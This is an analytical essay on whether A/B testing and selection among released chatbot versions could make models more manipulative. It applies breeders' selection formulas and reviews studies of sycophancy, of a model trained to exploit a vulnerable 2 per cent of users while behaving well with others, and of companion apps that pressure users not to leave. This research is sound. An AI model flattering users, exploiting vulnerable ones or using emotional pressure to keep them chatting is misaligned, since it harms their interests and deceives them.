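# Is selection among released AI model versions too weak to produce manipulation?

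## The argument that version selection is too weak

Companies that run AI chatbots replace the underlying model several times a year. They often have more than one candidate and choose partly by how users respond. Version selection means keeping, releasing or dropping whole versions according to how they score or how users respond. A version is a model, or an update to a model, that a developer releases or considers releasing as a product. If people respond better to a version that manipulates them, version selection could make chatbots more manipulative over the years, even though nobody at the company wants that. The usual answer is that the effect must be tiny, because developers choose among very few versions and shape a model's behaviour almost entirely in training.

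Suppose a developer runs an A/B test on four candidate updates, giving each to a random sample of users for two weeks and counting the share who come back every day. The shares are 31.0, 31.2, 30.7 and 32.1 per cent, and the developer ships the fourth. The return rate is the selection metric, the measure used to decide which candidate to keep. The fourth candidate may have been better at spreadsheets, or it may have praised people's business ideas or ended each answer with a question that invited another. The return rate would be the same in each case, so a developer who selects on it gets whatever behaviour raised it. OpenAI chose a GPT-4o update in much this way in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The return rate is an ordinary metric. OpenAI explains in *What we’re optimizing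 ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as a sign of usefulness, which it often is.

### How choosing differs from training

Gradient training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, each computed to raise a training score. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one form of it, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with reward signals, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Version selection doesn't change any weights, because the developer only chooses which of the four candidates the public will use.

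On that description, version selection looks like a cruder way of doing what training does, but it responds to effects that a training score can miss. A rating usually covers a single response or a short conversation, while return visits build up over days. A habit that makes people slightly more dependent on the chatbot could therefore raise the return rate without raising any rating.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a learner had to predict two random numbers, and the most accurate guess for both was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of the numbers immediately reduced accuracy but made the other number easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained by gradient steps alone almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then trained a population of learners and, at regular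 intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners now often gave up immediate accuracy to make their future task easier, even though the training score was unchanged, and more frequent replacement strengthened the effect. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection among 20 recommenders made users' interests drift faster and further than gradient training alone did. These are toy environments, and the selection ran repeatedly within one training run on exact copies of the winners, which is very different from a company picking an update every few months. But they show that selection applied on top of a training process can produce behaviour that the training process alone does not.

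### Three conditions

A single choice among four candidates changes a product only once. For repeated choices to have a cumulative effect, the models must meet conditions that biologists worked out for organisms. *Natural Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the best-known statement of these conditions, by the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. In 1978 Lewontin reworded the last condition so that offspring inherit the traits themselves. The later wording suits this question, which is whether a particular trait persists.

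For chatbots, variation means that the candidates differ in how manipulative they are. Differential success means that the more manipulative ones tend to do better on the selection metric. Inheritance is the share of a chosen version's traits that its successor keeps. If the developer builds next spring's four candidates from this autumn's winner, they may inherit its manner of speaking as well as its skills.

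All three conditions can hold without producing any change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha: parents with a trait may leave more offspring, and offspring may generally resemble their parents, but the parents who leave the most offspring may be the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. A developer could easily create this situation. Flattering versions might win the A/B tests, and successors might generally resemble their predecessors, but flattery would never accumulate if complaints led the developer to rebuild from an older model after each flattering winner.

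### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm has its ordinary meaning, though people with different values will disagree about which changes are harmful. On the paper's account, covertness also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it but does not agree.

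The hard part of defining manipulation is deciding whether to require intent, and Carroll and colleagues see problems with either choice. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, so a definition that requires it is difficult to apply. Without that requirement, the definition is too broad, because it would include a system that happened to do something covert and harmful once while trying out actions at random. "Manipulation" seems the wrong word for such an accident.

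The case for leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation is stronger than usual for version selection. The worry is that a manipulative habit could spread without the model or the company planning it, and a definition that required a plan would exclude that possibility from the start. The objection about accidents is also much weaker here, because a habit can move an average over thousands of users but a single lapse cannot. Manipulation here means influencing people covertly or by exploiting their weaknesses, in ways that serve the system's measured success rather than their interests. This definition is probably wider than Carroll and colleagues would like, because they think manipulation likely has to be covert, whereas it also covers flattery that a user sees through and comes back for anyway. It also extends their notion of incentive from the training reward to the selection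 metric. They take a step in that direction when they suggest that the outer loop of retraining and tuning recommender systems might push towards long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, goes further, arguing that where manipulation is concerned "the metrics may constitute the risk", since engagement and acceptance are the outcomes through which manipulation works.

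The definition covers a wide range of conduct, and the argument about version selection may be stronger at one end of that range than at the other. Sycophancy, at the mild end, means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic model can treat everyone alike, whereas targeted manipulation requires a model to identify the people on whom a tactic will work and behave well with everyone else.

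In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced targeted manipulation by gradient training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on approval from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, only 2 per cent of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and encourage the behaviour, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. Its scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those before training.

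Candidate versions will differ in warmth and agreeableness more or less by accident, so a choice among four can easily land on the most flattering. A working strategy for finding and exploiting a small minority of users has many parts, so it is much less likely to appear complete in one of four candidates. It would also raise the metric less. A version that got a vulnerable 2 per cent of users to return 20 percentage points more often, and changed nothing for anyone else, would raise the overall rate by 0.4 of a point, less than half of the fourth candidate's lead in the example above. However, testers would find the behaviour harder to notice because its overall effect would be so small.

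### The four premises

The argument that version selection is too weak to matter rests on four premises, and they do different work.

Developers choose among a handful of versions a few times a year. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. This gives selection few opportunities to shape a model's behavior, and chance variation in A/B test results will decide some of the choices.

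Developers also test candidate models heavily. OpenAI said in May 2025 that before an A/B test, a candidate goes through evaluation datasets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, long sessions with in-house specialists, and safety evaluations that can block a launch. These tests add counter-selection, the rejection of variants because they show an unwanted trait. If the tests work, a manipulative candidate never reaches the stage at which users could reward it.

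Engineers design the differences between versions rather than introducing them at random. An update combines adjustments that were each made for a purpose and tested separately, so candidates should differ mainly in what the engineers were working on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its model, where AI systems change by a directed walk through possible programs and humans decide which lineages to amplify. Designed variation limits the number of manipulative candidates, but how much depends on side effects, because a change made for one purpose can alter behaviour the engineers did not consider.

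Gradient training also exerts far more pressure than version selection. It rates individual responses and adjusts the weights repeatedly, whereas version selection is a single decision about a finished model. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model had been trained for safety. Someone who accepts this premise will want to monitor the training score rather than the A/B tests. But version selection could be much weaker than gradient training and still strong enough to matter, particularly if a developer keeps user approval out of the training score and then uses it to decide which version to release.

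The researcher Daniel Paleka, who is worried about A/B testing, gives the clearest short statement of its weakness. He compares it to reinforcement learning with a reward of either 0 or 1, since the developer proposes an update and keeps it only if the metric does not fall. He still argues that A/B tests will implicitly optimise chatbots for user retention, which is easier to measure than helpfulness and closer to revenue. Making a model more helpful is difficult, he reasons, and there are easier ways to keep users. A model could avoid correcting them, hesitate to admit ignorance in case they try a competitor, or tolerate a one-sided attachment. This can happen even if engineers aren't aiming for retention, because changing one line in a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) affects how the model handles every query.

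Paleka calls the total optimisation power of A/B testing "quite low", at one bit of information per proposed update. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, in this case whether to ship the update. Picking one of four candidates supplies at most two bits, spread across everything that affects the metric, from speed to spelling. He does not expect A/B testing to have played a major role in shaping models so far, but he is concerned about its future use. OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes software for A/B tests, in September 2025, and Paleka imagines fine-tunes, system prompts and product features being tested constantly on some fraction of users.

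### The reply from numbers

His picture suggests the main reply, which is that released versions are a small part of what people use. A variant is any distinct working system built on a model. Besides versions, there are three common kinds: fine-tunes, which developers make by training an existing model further on additional data; system prompts; and agent configurations, which are the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into a system that acts. One model can have a great many variants. Thousands of businesses write their own, mostly without a laboratory's testing staff, and many keep whichever ones sell.

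Every premise of the argument is weaker for agents built on the same model. There are many variants, they are often lightly tested, and when software rewrites their prompts, the differences between them need not be designed in any strong sense. The comparison with gradient training also changes, because two agents that run on the same model with different system prompts have identical weights. However powerful the training was, it cannot explain why one outsells the other.

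Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created the three conditions using only prompts. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Agents that went bankrupt left the market and were replaced by agents with altered copies of the prompts of the five most profitable survivors. In one version of the market, agents paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so selection for brevity lowered accuracy. This is a correlated shift, in which a trait nobody selected for changes because it is correlated with the selection metric. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback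 or had any memory. When agents left at random instead, accuracy drifted upwards, so the changes to prompts alone do not explain the fall.

The result from Pilgrim and colleagues concerns bad arithmetic, not manipulation, and they deliberately chose two traits with a known link. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) formally models how the number of variants affects adaptation. In the model, agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. More variants always speed up adaptation, but if the evaluation rewards the wrong target, the agents approach that target faster while their measured performance keeps improving. The returns diminish as variants are added. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 only doubles it. On hard problems, the gain levels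 off.

A defender of the four premises can accept both results and still object that many variants do not by themselves make a population under selection. In the simulated market, every new agent descended from a profitable one because the experimenters made that the rule. If a shop writes a pushy system prompt and profits from it, the prompt spreads only if somebody copies it, or if a supplier notices the sales and makes its next template pushy too.

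## How far a choice among a few versions can shift a trait

The company that makes a model installs the winning version for every user at once, so the version doesn't have to spread by being copied. Selection among versions is limited by how few candidates there are and how rarely anyone chooses among them. Animal breeders have a similar problem, since they choose parents by an imperfect measurement of a trait and want to know how much the trait will shift in the next generation. Their formulas apply to version selection with little change.

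### Counting the candidates

OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it made more than five choices, because it often tests the adjustments in an update separately before combining them. The April 2025 update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account does not include the number of adjustments or finished candidates the company rejected.

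The pace has risen since then, though by less than the number of new model names suggests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list eight model releases or updates between January and August 2026. They omit at least one, GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 登場* (2026), the Chinese edition of the announcement. Four of the eight changed the Instant models, the fast models that OpenAI tunes for everyday conversation, which is a rate of six or seven changes a year, compared with five for GPT-4o. The other four were a coding model, two reasoning models and a small model that served partly as a fallback for people who had reached their usage limits.

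Dated announcements also miss some versions. OpenAI writes in its developer changelog that one model's underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". One product can also contain several versions at once. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices, lists an update of 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans but left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged.

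Counts of product changes are much higher. Paleka counted five announced updates that affected his use of ChatGPT in October 2025, and 92 changes in the same month to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's model notes for that month list only one model update, so most of his five were probably changes to the product around the model. The 92 presumably include many fixes and new features that don't affect how the agent treats people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 also mix model and product changes, listing both a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and a new way to pay in Vietnam.

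Some product changes involve selection on user response. In January 2026 OpenAI cut the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning because it observed that users preferred faster answers. It changed a setting and released no new version.

Outsiders rarely see the candidates a company drops. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified some on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models that Meta tested just before launching Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard. Singh and colleagues say that developers very commonly choose among several finished candidates of similar quality at the end of development.

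Twenty-seven versions is therefore a better guide than four to how many a large company can consider. That number may still overstate how much choice went into the model users get, because companies didn't have to release the same model they entered on the leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### From a score to a shift

In the earlier A/B test example, the four return rates averaged 31.25 per cent and the winner's was 32.1 per cent, a lead of 0.85 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the candidates spread around their average, was 0.6 percentage points. The selection intensity is the winner's lead divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.4 here.

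It was a slightly lucky draw. If scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the best of four is 1.03 standard deviations above the average in a typical test. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral behind such figures. For the best of n candidates it is

i(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at the score x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Any of the n candidates could be the one that scores x, and the other n − 1 must all score less, which is why Φ(x) appears to that power. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways of computing i(n) and gives a simple ceiling for it, √(2 ln n), which rises more and more slowly as n grows.

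Breeders' tables would overstate the selection intensity for a company with few candidates. Keeping the top quarter of a large herd gives an intensity of 1.27, according to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on quantitative genetics. Keeping the best one of four gives only 1.03, because a group of four will sometimes contain no good candidate.

The selection intensity describes the metric. To get from there to manipulation, call the correlation between manipulation and a version's true effect on the metric r. A test measures the true effect plus noise from the particular users who happened to take part. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true differences between candidates. A correlation is a ratio with the standard deviation of the score in its denominator, and noise inflates that standard deviation, so the correlation between manipulation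 and the measured score is only r times the square root of the reliability. If both are normally distributed, a candidate that scores one standard deviation above average will on average be r × √reliability standard deviations above average in manipulation. For the best of n,

correlated shift = i(n) × r × √reliability

in standard deviations of manipulation among the candidates.

Walsh (2016) writes the breeder's equation in the same form, as the product of selection intensity, accuracy and spread. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures in an animal and what the animal passes on.

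With four candidates, a correlation (r) of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.5, the shift is 1.03 × 0.3 × 0.71, or about 0.22. Both the correlation and the reliability are illustrative, here and in the following table, which uses r = 0.3 throughout.

| Candidates | Selection intensity | Shift at reliability 0.5 | Shift at reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
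| 10 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.93 | 1.31 |

Going from four candidates to 100,000 multiplies the shift by a little over four. Meta's 27 candidates would give a selection intensity of about 2.0, roughly twice the intensity for four candidates.

A shift of 0.22 standard deviations is hard to see in any single choice. The winner would be more manipulative than the average candidate about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the company chose at random. The practical effect depends on how much the candidates differ. If they flatter users in 10 per cent of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winner will typically flatter users in about 10.4 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points, the figure is about 10.04 per cent, an increase too small for anyone to notice.

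### Better tests and smaller changes

A company can raise reliability more easily than the other inputs, by enrolling more users. With about 12,000 users for each candidate in the earlier example, chance would account for half of the variation in return rates, so reliability would be 0.5. With 100,000 users each, the same four candidates would give a reliability of about 0.9, and the expected shift in manipulation would rise from 0.22 to 0.29. The shift grows because a more accurate test is better at identifying the version that users return to most, and so selects more strongly for any trait correlated with returning.

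Singh and colleagues measured how much noise a smaller test can leave. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Chatbot Arena twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Picking the better copy would raise the published score without changing the product. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing the best of several candidates, but they report about 100 points for 10 candidates in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

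OpenAI tests adjustments one at a time, which could make selection stronger than choosing among whole versions. Suppose an update consists of 16 independent adjustments that contribute equally to the differences between updates, and the company keeps each one that raises the metric. With perfectly accurate tests and r at 0.3, the expected shift in manipulation is 0.48, compared with 0.31 for the best of four whole updates. But the effect of a single adjustment is small and therefore hard to detect. If each test is as noisy as a whole-update test with reliability 0.5, the expected shift falls to 0.12.

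So the number of changes, including Claude Code's 92 in a month, matters only as far as the company can measure the effect of each one. What the company measures also matters, because a change that passes because it improves mathematics scores has not been selected for user approval.

### Repeated choices

Suppose the developer builds each round of candidates from the last winner and they keep a share h of its departure from the original average. Choosing the best of the new candidates then adds a further shift, s. After k rounds the expected departure is

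s × (1 − hᵏ) / (1 − h)

and it approaches s / (1 − h) as the rounds continue.

With s at 0.22 and h at 0.3, the departure is 0.22 after the first round, 0.29 after the second and 0.31 after the third. It stays there because each release loses most of what the previous one gained. With h at 0.9, the departure reaches about 1.4 after ten rounds and would eventually level off near 2.2. With h at 1, it has no limit and reaches about 2.2 after ten rounds. At that point, a typical version would be more manipulative than 98 of every 100 of the original candidates. Ten rounds take about two years at five or six updates a year.

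Inheritance therefore matters more than the number of candidates. If a company tests 100 candidates a round and h is 0.3, the shift in the trait levels off at 0.76, about a third of what a company with four candidates and complete inheritance reaches in ten rounds. Each GPT-4o update involved new post-training, which is some reason to expect h to be below 1, but how far below depends on how developers build successors.

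These figures are averages over many imaginary companies, and individual companies would differ widely. Most of the variation in manipulativeness among winners is unrelated to their scores, and with complete inheritance this variation accumulates too. After ten rounds, the standard deviation between companies would be about 3.1, larger than the average rise of 2.2, and about a quarter of companies would have a version less manipulative than the one they started with. Biologists call this kind of random change drift, and it is why Pilgrim and colleagues needed a comparison market in which agents left at random.

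A rise or fall in flattery at one company over two years would therefore be weak evidence for or against selection. Average flattery across the industry could still rise if many companies select on similar metrics.

### Traits that a version has or lacks

A standard deviation suits warmth or agreeableness, which every version has to some degree. A working strategy for exploiting a few vulnerable users is closer to all or nothing, and for such a trait the main obstacle is that no candidate may have it. If each of n candidates independently has it with probability p, the probability that at least one does is

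1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.1, four candidates give a 34 per cent chance that the strategy is present in at least one of them, and 100 candidates make it practically certain. When p is 0.01, the chances are 4 per cent and 63 per cent. Selection can therefore act on a common trait even with only four candidates. For a rare trait, going from four candidates to 100 raises the chance about 16-fold, whereas the table above shows less than a threefold difference for traits that vary by degree.

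For the strategy to be released, the company must also choose a candidate that has it. In the earlier illustration, getting a vulnerable 2 per cent of users to return more often raised the overall return rate by 0.4 of a point, about two-thirds of a standard deviation in the A/B test. The company would choose a candidate with that advantage from among four about 44 per cent of the time, instead of 25 per cent. With p at 0.01, the chance that the company releases a model with the strategy is then about 1.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if it chose at random.

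The strategy is more likely to appear at least once over several rounds than in a single round. With four new candidates in each of ten rounds, there are 40 candidates, and at p = 0.01 the chance that at least one has the strategy is 33 per cent. Whether the strategy then persists depends, again, on inheritance.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) analyses best-of-n, a close relative of version selection. A program draws n answers from one model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return only answers the model already produces, so its chance of finding a rare way to cheat the score depends on how often the model produces one and on the number of draws. A company choosing among finished versions faces the same limits, except that its draws come from a development process and each costs far more.

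### Bits of selection

Paleka's measure of one bit per proposed update extends to larger choices. Identifying one winner among n candidates takes log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four candidates, 6.6 for 100 and 16.6 for 100,000. Each bit can at most double the probability of getting a particular kind of version, so a choice among four can raise a 1 per cent chance to at most 4 per cent. This agrees with the calculation for rare traits.

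Most choices shift a trait by less than the maximum. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives how far picking the best of n answers moves the distribution of answers on average. The shift is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which for n = 4 is about 0.9 bits, compared with a maximum of 2. Only candidates at the very top of the range become four times as likely to be chosen. Those a little lower gain less, and those near the bottom are almost never chosen.

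*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that even this smaller figure can be too high. In some of its constructed examples, drawing more answers changes almost nothing over a long range, until there are enough for a rare, higher-scoring one to turn up. If a company tests 27 near-copies of one model, the extra copies could likewise make almost no difference.

The same arithmetic explains why selection can pick out a complex strategy that a candidate already has, but has trouble assembling one from features that arise by chance. Suppose a strategy needs ten features, such as recognising a lonely user, choosing a tactic that works on lonely people and behaving well with everyone else. If each feature appears independently in half of all candidates, one candidate in 1,024 has all ten. The chance that a group of four includes such a candidate is 0.4 per cent. If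 the strategy needs 30 features, the chance is only about one in 10,000 even with 100,000 candidates.

Selection could assemble the strategy gradually if each feature raised the metric on its own and later versions kept it. At 2 bits a round, ten features would take at least five rounds, and many more in practice, because speed, accuracy and price also affect which version is chosen. But selection by the metric cannot favour a feature that does not yet affect it. For example, a tactic for lonely users may be useless until the model can recognise them, and recognising them may not raise the metric until the model has a tactic.

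This argument assumes that the strategy's features come together by chance. Gradient training, which uses far more feedback, may already have combined them, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. If a company's training process produces such a strategy in one candidate out of ten, the strategy's complexity no longer keeps it from being selected, and a choice among four candidates has a fair chance of finding it. The risk depends on how often the development process produces the strategy, which complexity alone doesn't determine.

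### Where the formula fails

The selection intensities in the table assume that scores follow a normal distribution, but with four candidates the shape of the distribution hardly matters. The best of four would be 1.04 standard deviations above average if scores were spread evenly between two limits, and 1.08 if they followed an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high scores. With 100 candidates, the figures are 1.70 for the even spread and 4.19 for the exponential, compared with 2.51 for the normal. With 100,000 candidates, the even spread gives 1.73 and the exponential 11.1. The estimate for a handful of versions is therefore fairly safe, but any estimate for a very large population depends on how high its highest scores are, which nobody has measured for manipulation.

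The formula also assumes that the relation between manipulation and the metric is a straight line. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains that when the relation between parents and offspring is curved, two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages. The relation between flattery and the metric is probably curved, because a little flattery may bring people back and a lot may repel them. If so, r would shrink and then change sign as versions became more flattering. The total of 2.2 after ten rounds does not account for this.

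Selection also reduces variation, at least in animals. *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance* (Dekkers) gives formulas for the loss, both in the trait that breeders select on and in traits correlated with it. At the illustrative values used here, selection would remove at most about 4.5 per cent of the variance in manipulation per round, because manipulation is only weakly connected with the measured score. But if a company builds all its new candidates from one winner, the differences between them have to come from whatever its engineers change next. If those changes have no side effects on manipulation, selection among the candidates can't shift it, however strong r is.

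According to the textbook chapter, the response to one generation of selection is reasonably predictable, but the response over many generations is much less so. So even if the inputs are right, the 0.22 for a single round is more reliable than the 2.2 for ten.

The answer depends most on r, because r also sets the direction of the shift. A metric can be inaccurate without favouring manipulation. Wahi gives the example of a score that overrates every answer by the same amount, which leaves the ranking correct and selection harmless. If people tend to leave a chatbot that manipulates them, r is negative and selection reduces manipulation. At r = −0.3, ten rounds with complete inheritance would make the typical version 2.2 standard deviations less manipulative than the original candidates.

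## Whether user metrics favour manipulative versions

To measure r directly, a company would have to score many of its candidate versions for manipulation and compare those scores with their A/B test results. Companies don't publish such comparisons. The next best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change how a chatbot treats users and record whether the users like it better, trust it more or stay longer.

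### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking had. Participants then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

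Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live chat, they rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale, or 13 per cent, and their trust in it rose by 8 to 9 per cent. They also became about 25 per cent more certain that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. So sycophancy improved the ratings a company might collect while making people worse at handling their own conflicts.

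The experiments probably overstate what a company gains from flattery. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference in how people responded must come from their dislike of being condemned, and no company is likely to test a candidate that condemns everyone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

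The sycophantic chatbot also endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the experiment compares roughly what people have now with a much harsher chatbot. It suggests that a company would lose some goodwill by making its chatbot much more critical, but it gives little evidence on whether even more flattery would gain any.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. A model wrote each of its replies, and a second pass removed any validating language. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood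 them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Both sets of experiments concern personal problems, where people have most reason to want support. The preference looks weaker across the full range of chatbot requests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human judgements of AI answers, including votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreement was appropriate.

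*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used system prompts to give an assistant different personalities for everyday tasks. On a benchmark of opinions, the ordinary assistant agreed with the user 71.7 per cent of the time and the most sycophantic one 89.5 per cent. The study found no significant differences between the ordinary assistant and the sycophantic ones on the user measures where it compared them. That doesn't rule out a small effect, and developers can detect and act on one using an A/B test with many thousands of users.

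### What size of r this implies

The effect on return intentions in the live chat was about 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the width of the published confidence interval. Two candidate versions would differ far less than the chatbots in that experiment. If the gap between them were a twentieth as large, and people's actual returns responded as strongly as their stated intentions, the difference in returns would be about 0.015 standard deviations. In an A/B test with 12,000 users per version, random error would be about that large. With 100,000 users per version, the difference would be more than three times the random error.

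Even a detectable effect doesn't give r, which also depends on how much else differs between the candidates. If manipulation is unrelated to their other traits,

r = b × (spread of manipulation) / (spread of true effects on the metric)

where b is the change in the metric caused by one unit more of manipulation, and each spread is a standard deviation among the candidates. In the earlier example, the candidates' measured return rates had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With a reliability of 0.5, the true differences had a standard deviation of about 0.42. For r to be 0.3, a version that flatters users in 12 per cent of answers instead of 10 would have to raise the return rate by about 0.13 points, or 13 more people in every 10,000. That is a small effect, and the experiments make it believable without establishing it.

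Awkwardly, the formula also implies that r rises when a company screens carefully. If the company first discards every candidate that falls short on intelligence or safety, the remaining ones will be more alike in those respects. The second spread shrinks, so differences in manner explain more of the A/B result. The test also becomes less reliable, but this only partly offsets the rise in r.

### Pressure at the goodbye

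Companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot and earn more when people stay longer, provide evidence about harsher manipulation than flattery. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, 200 times for each app. Five apps replied with emotional pressure in 37 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The audit shows that the behaviour is common, but it can't show whether designers wrote it, it arose in training, or it survived because users responded.

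De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
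|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every form of pressure kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. With the other tactics, anger led people to write more but not to stay longer. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users were being polite, including one who told the pleading chatbot to take care of itself.

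A company that counted messages would have recorded all of this as engagement. It would have ranked the grabbed-arm reply second of the six, although that reply made people most want to quit. A company that tracked cancellations would probably have ranked it last. The same behaviour can therefore have a positive r on one metric and a negative r on another.

The hint kept people in the conversation longest, and their intention to leave the app was no higher than after a neutral farewell, even though they rated the hint as more manipulative. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. If a company switched from counting messages to counting cancellations, it would discourage the clumsy tactics but not the hint.

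The data on intention to leave come from people who read a single exchange with an imaginary app. Someone who heard every night that their companion had one more thing to say might tire of it.

### Whether buyers correct it

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks consumer choice puts fairly benign pressure on AI models. In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he compares it with the choice of mates. Some women may prefer men who sleep around, and this preference can persist even if it is bad for them, because their sons may sleep around too and spread the women's genes. An AI model "reproduces" only if its customers are happy, so that they buy the next one, the company makes more of what sold, and other people copy their choice. Cowen grants that this rewards sycophancy as well as usefulness, but he sees nothing in it comparable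 to the preference for unfaithful men. He makes an exception for military buyers, who will pay for obedience and for models that are effective at killing. Even there, he thinks the danger comes from bad or mistaken people rather than the models' own tendencies.

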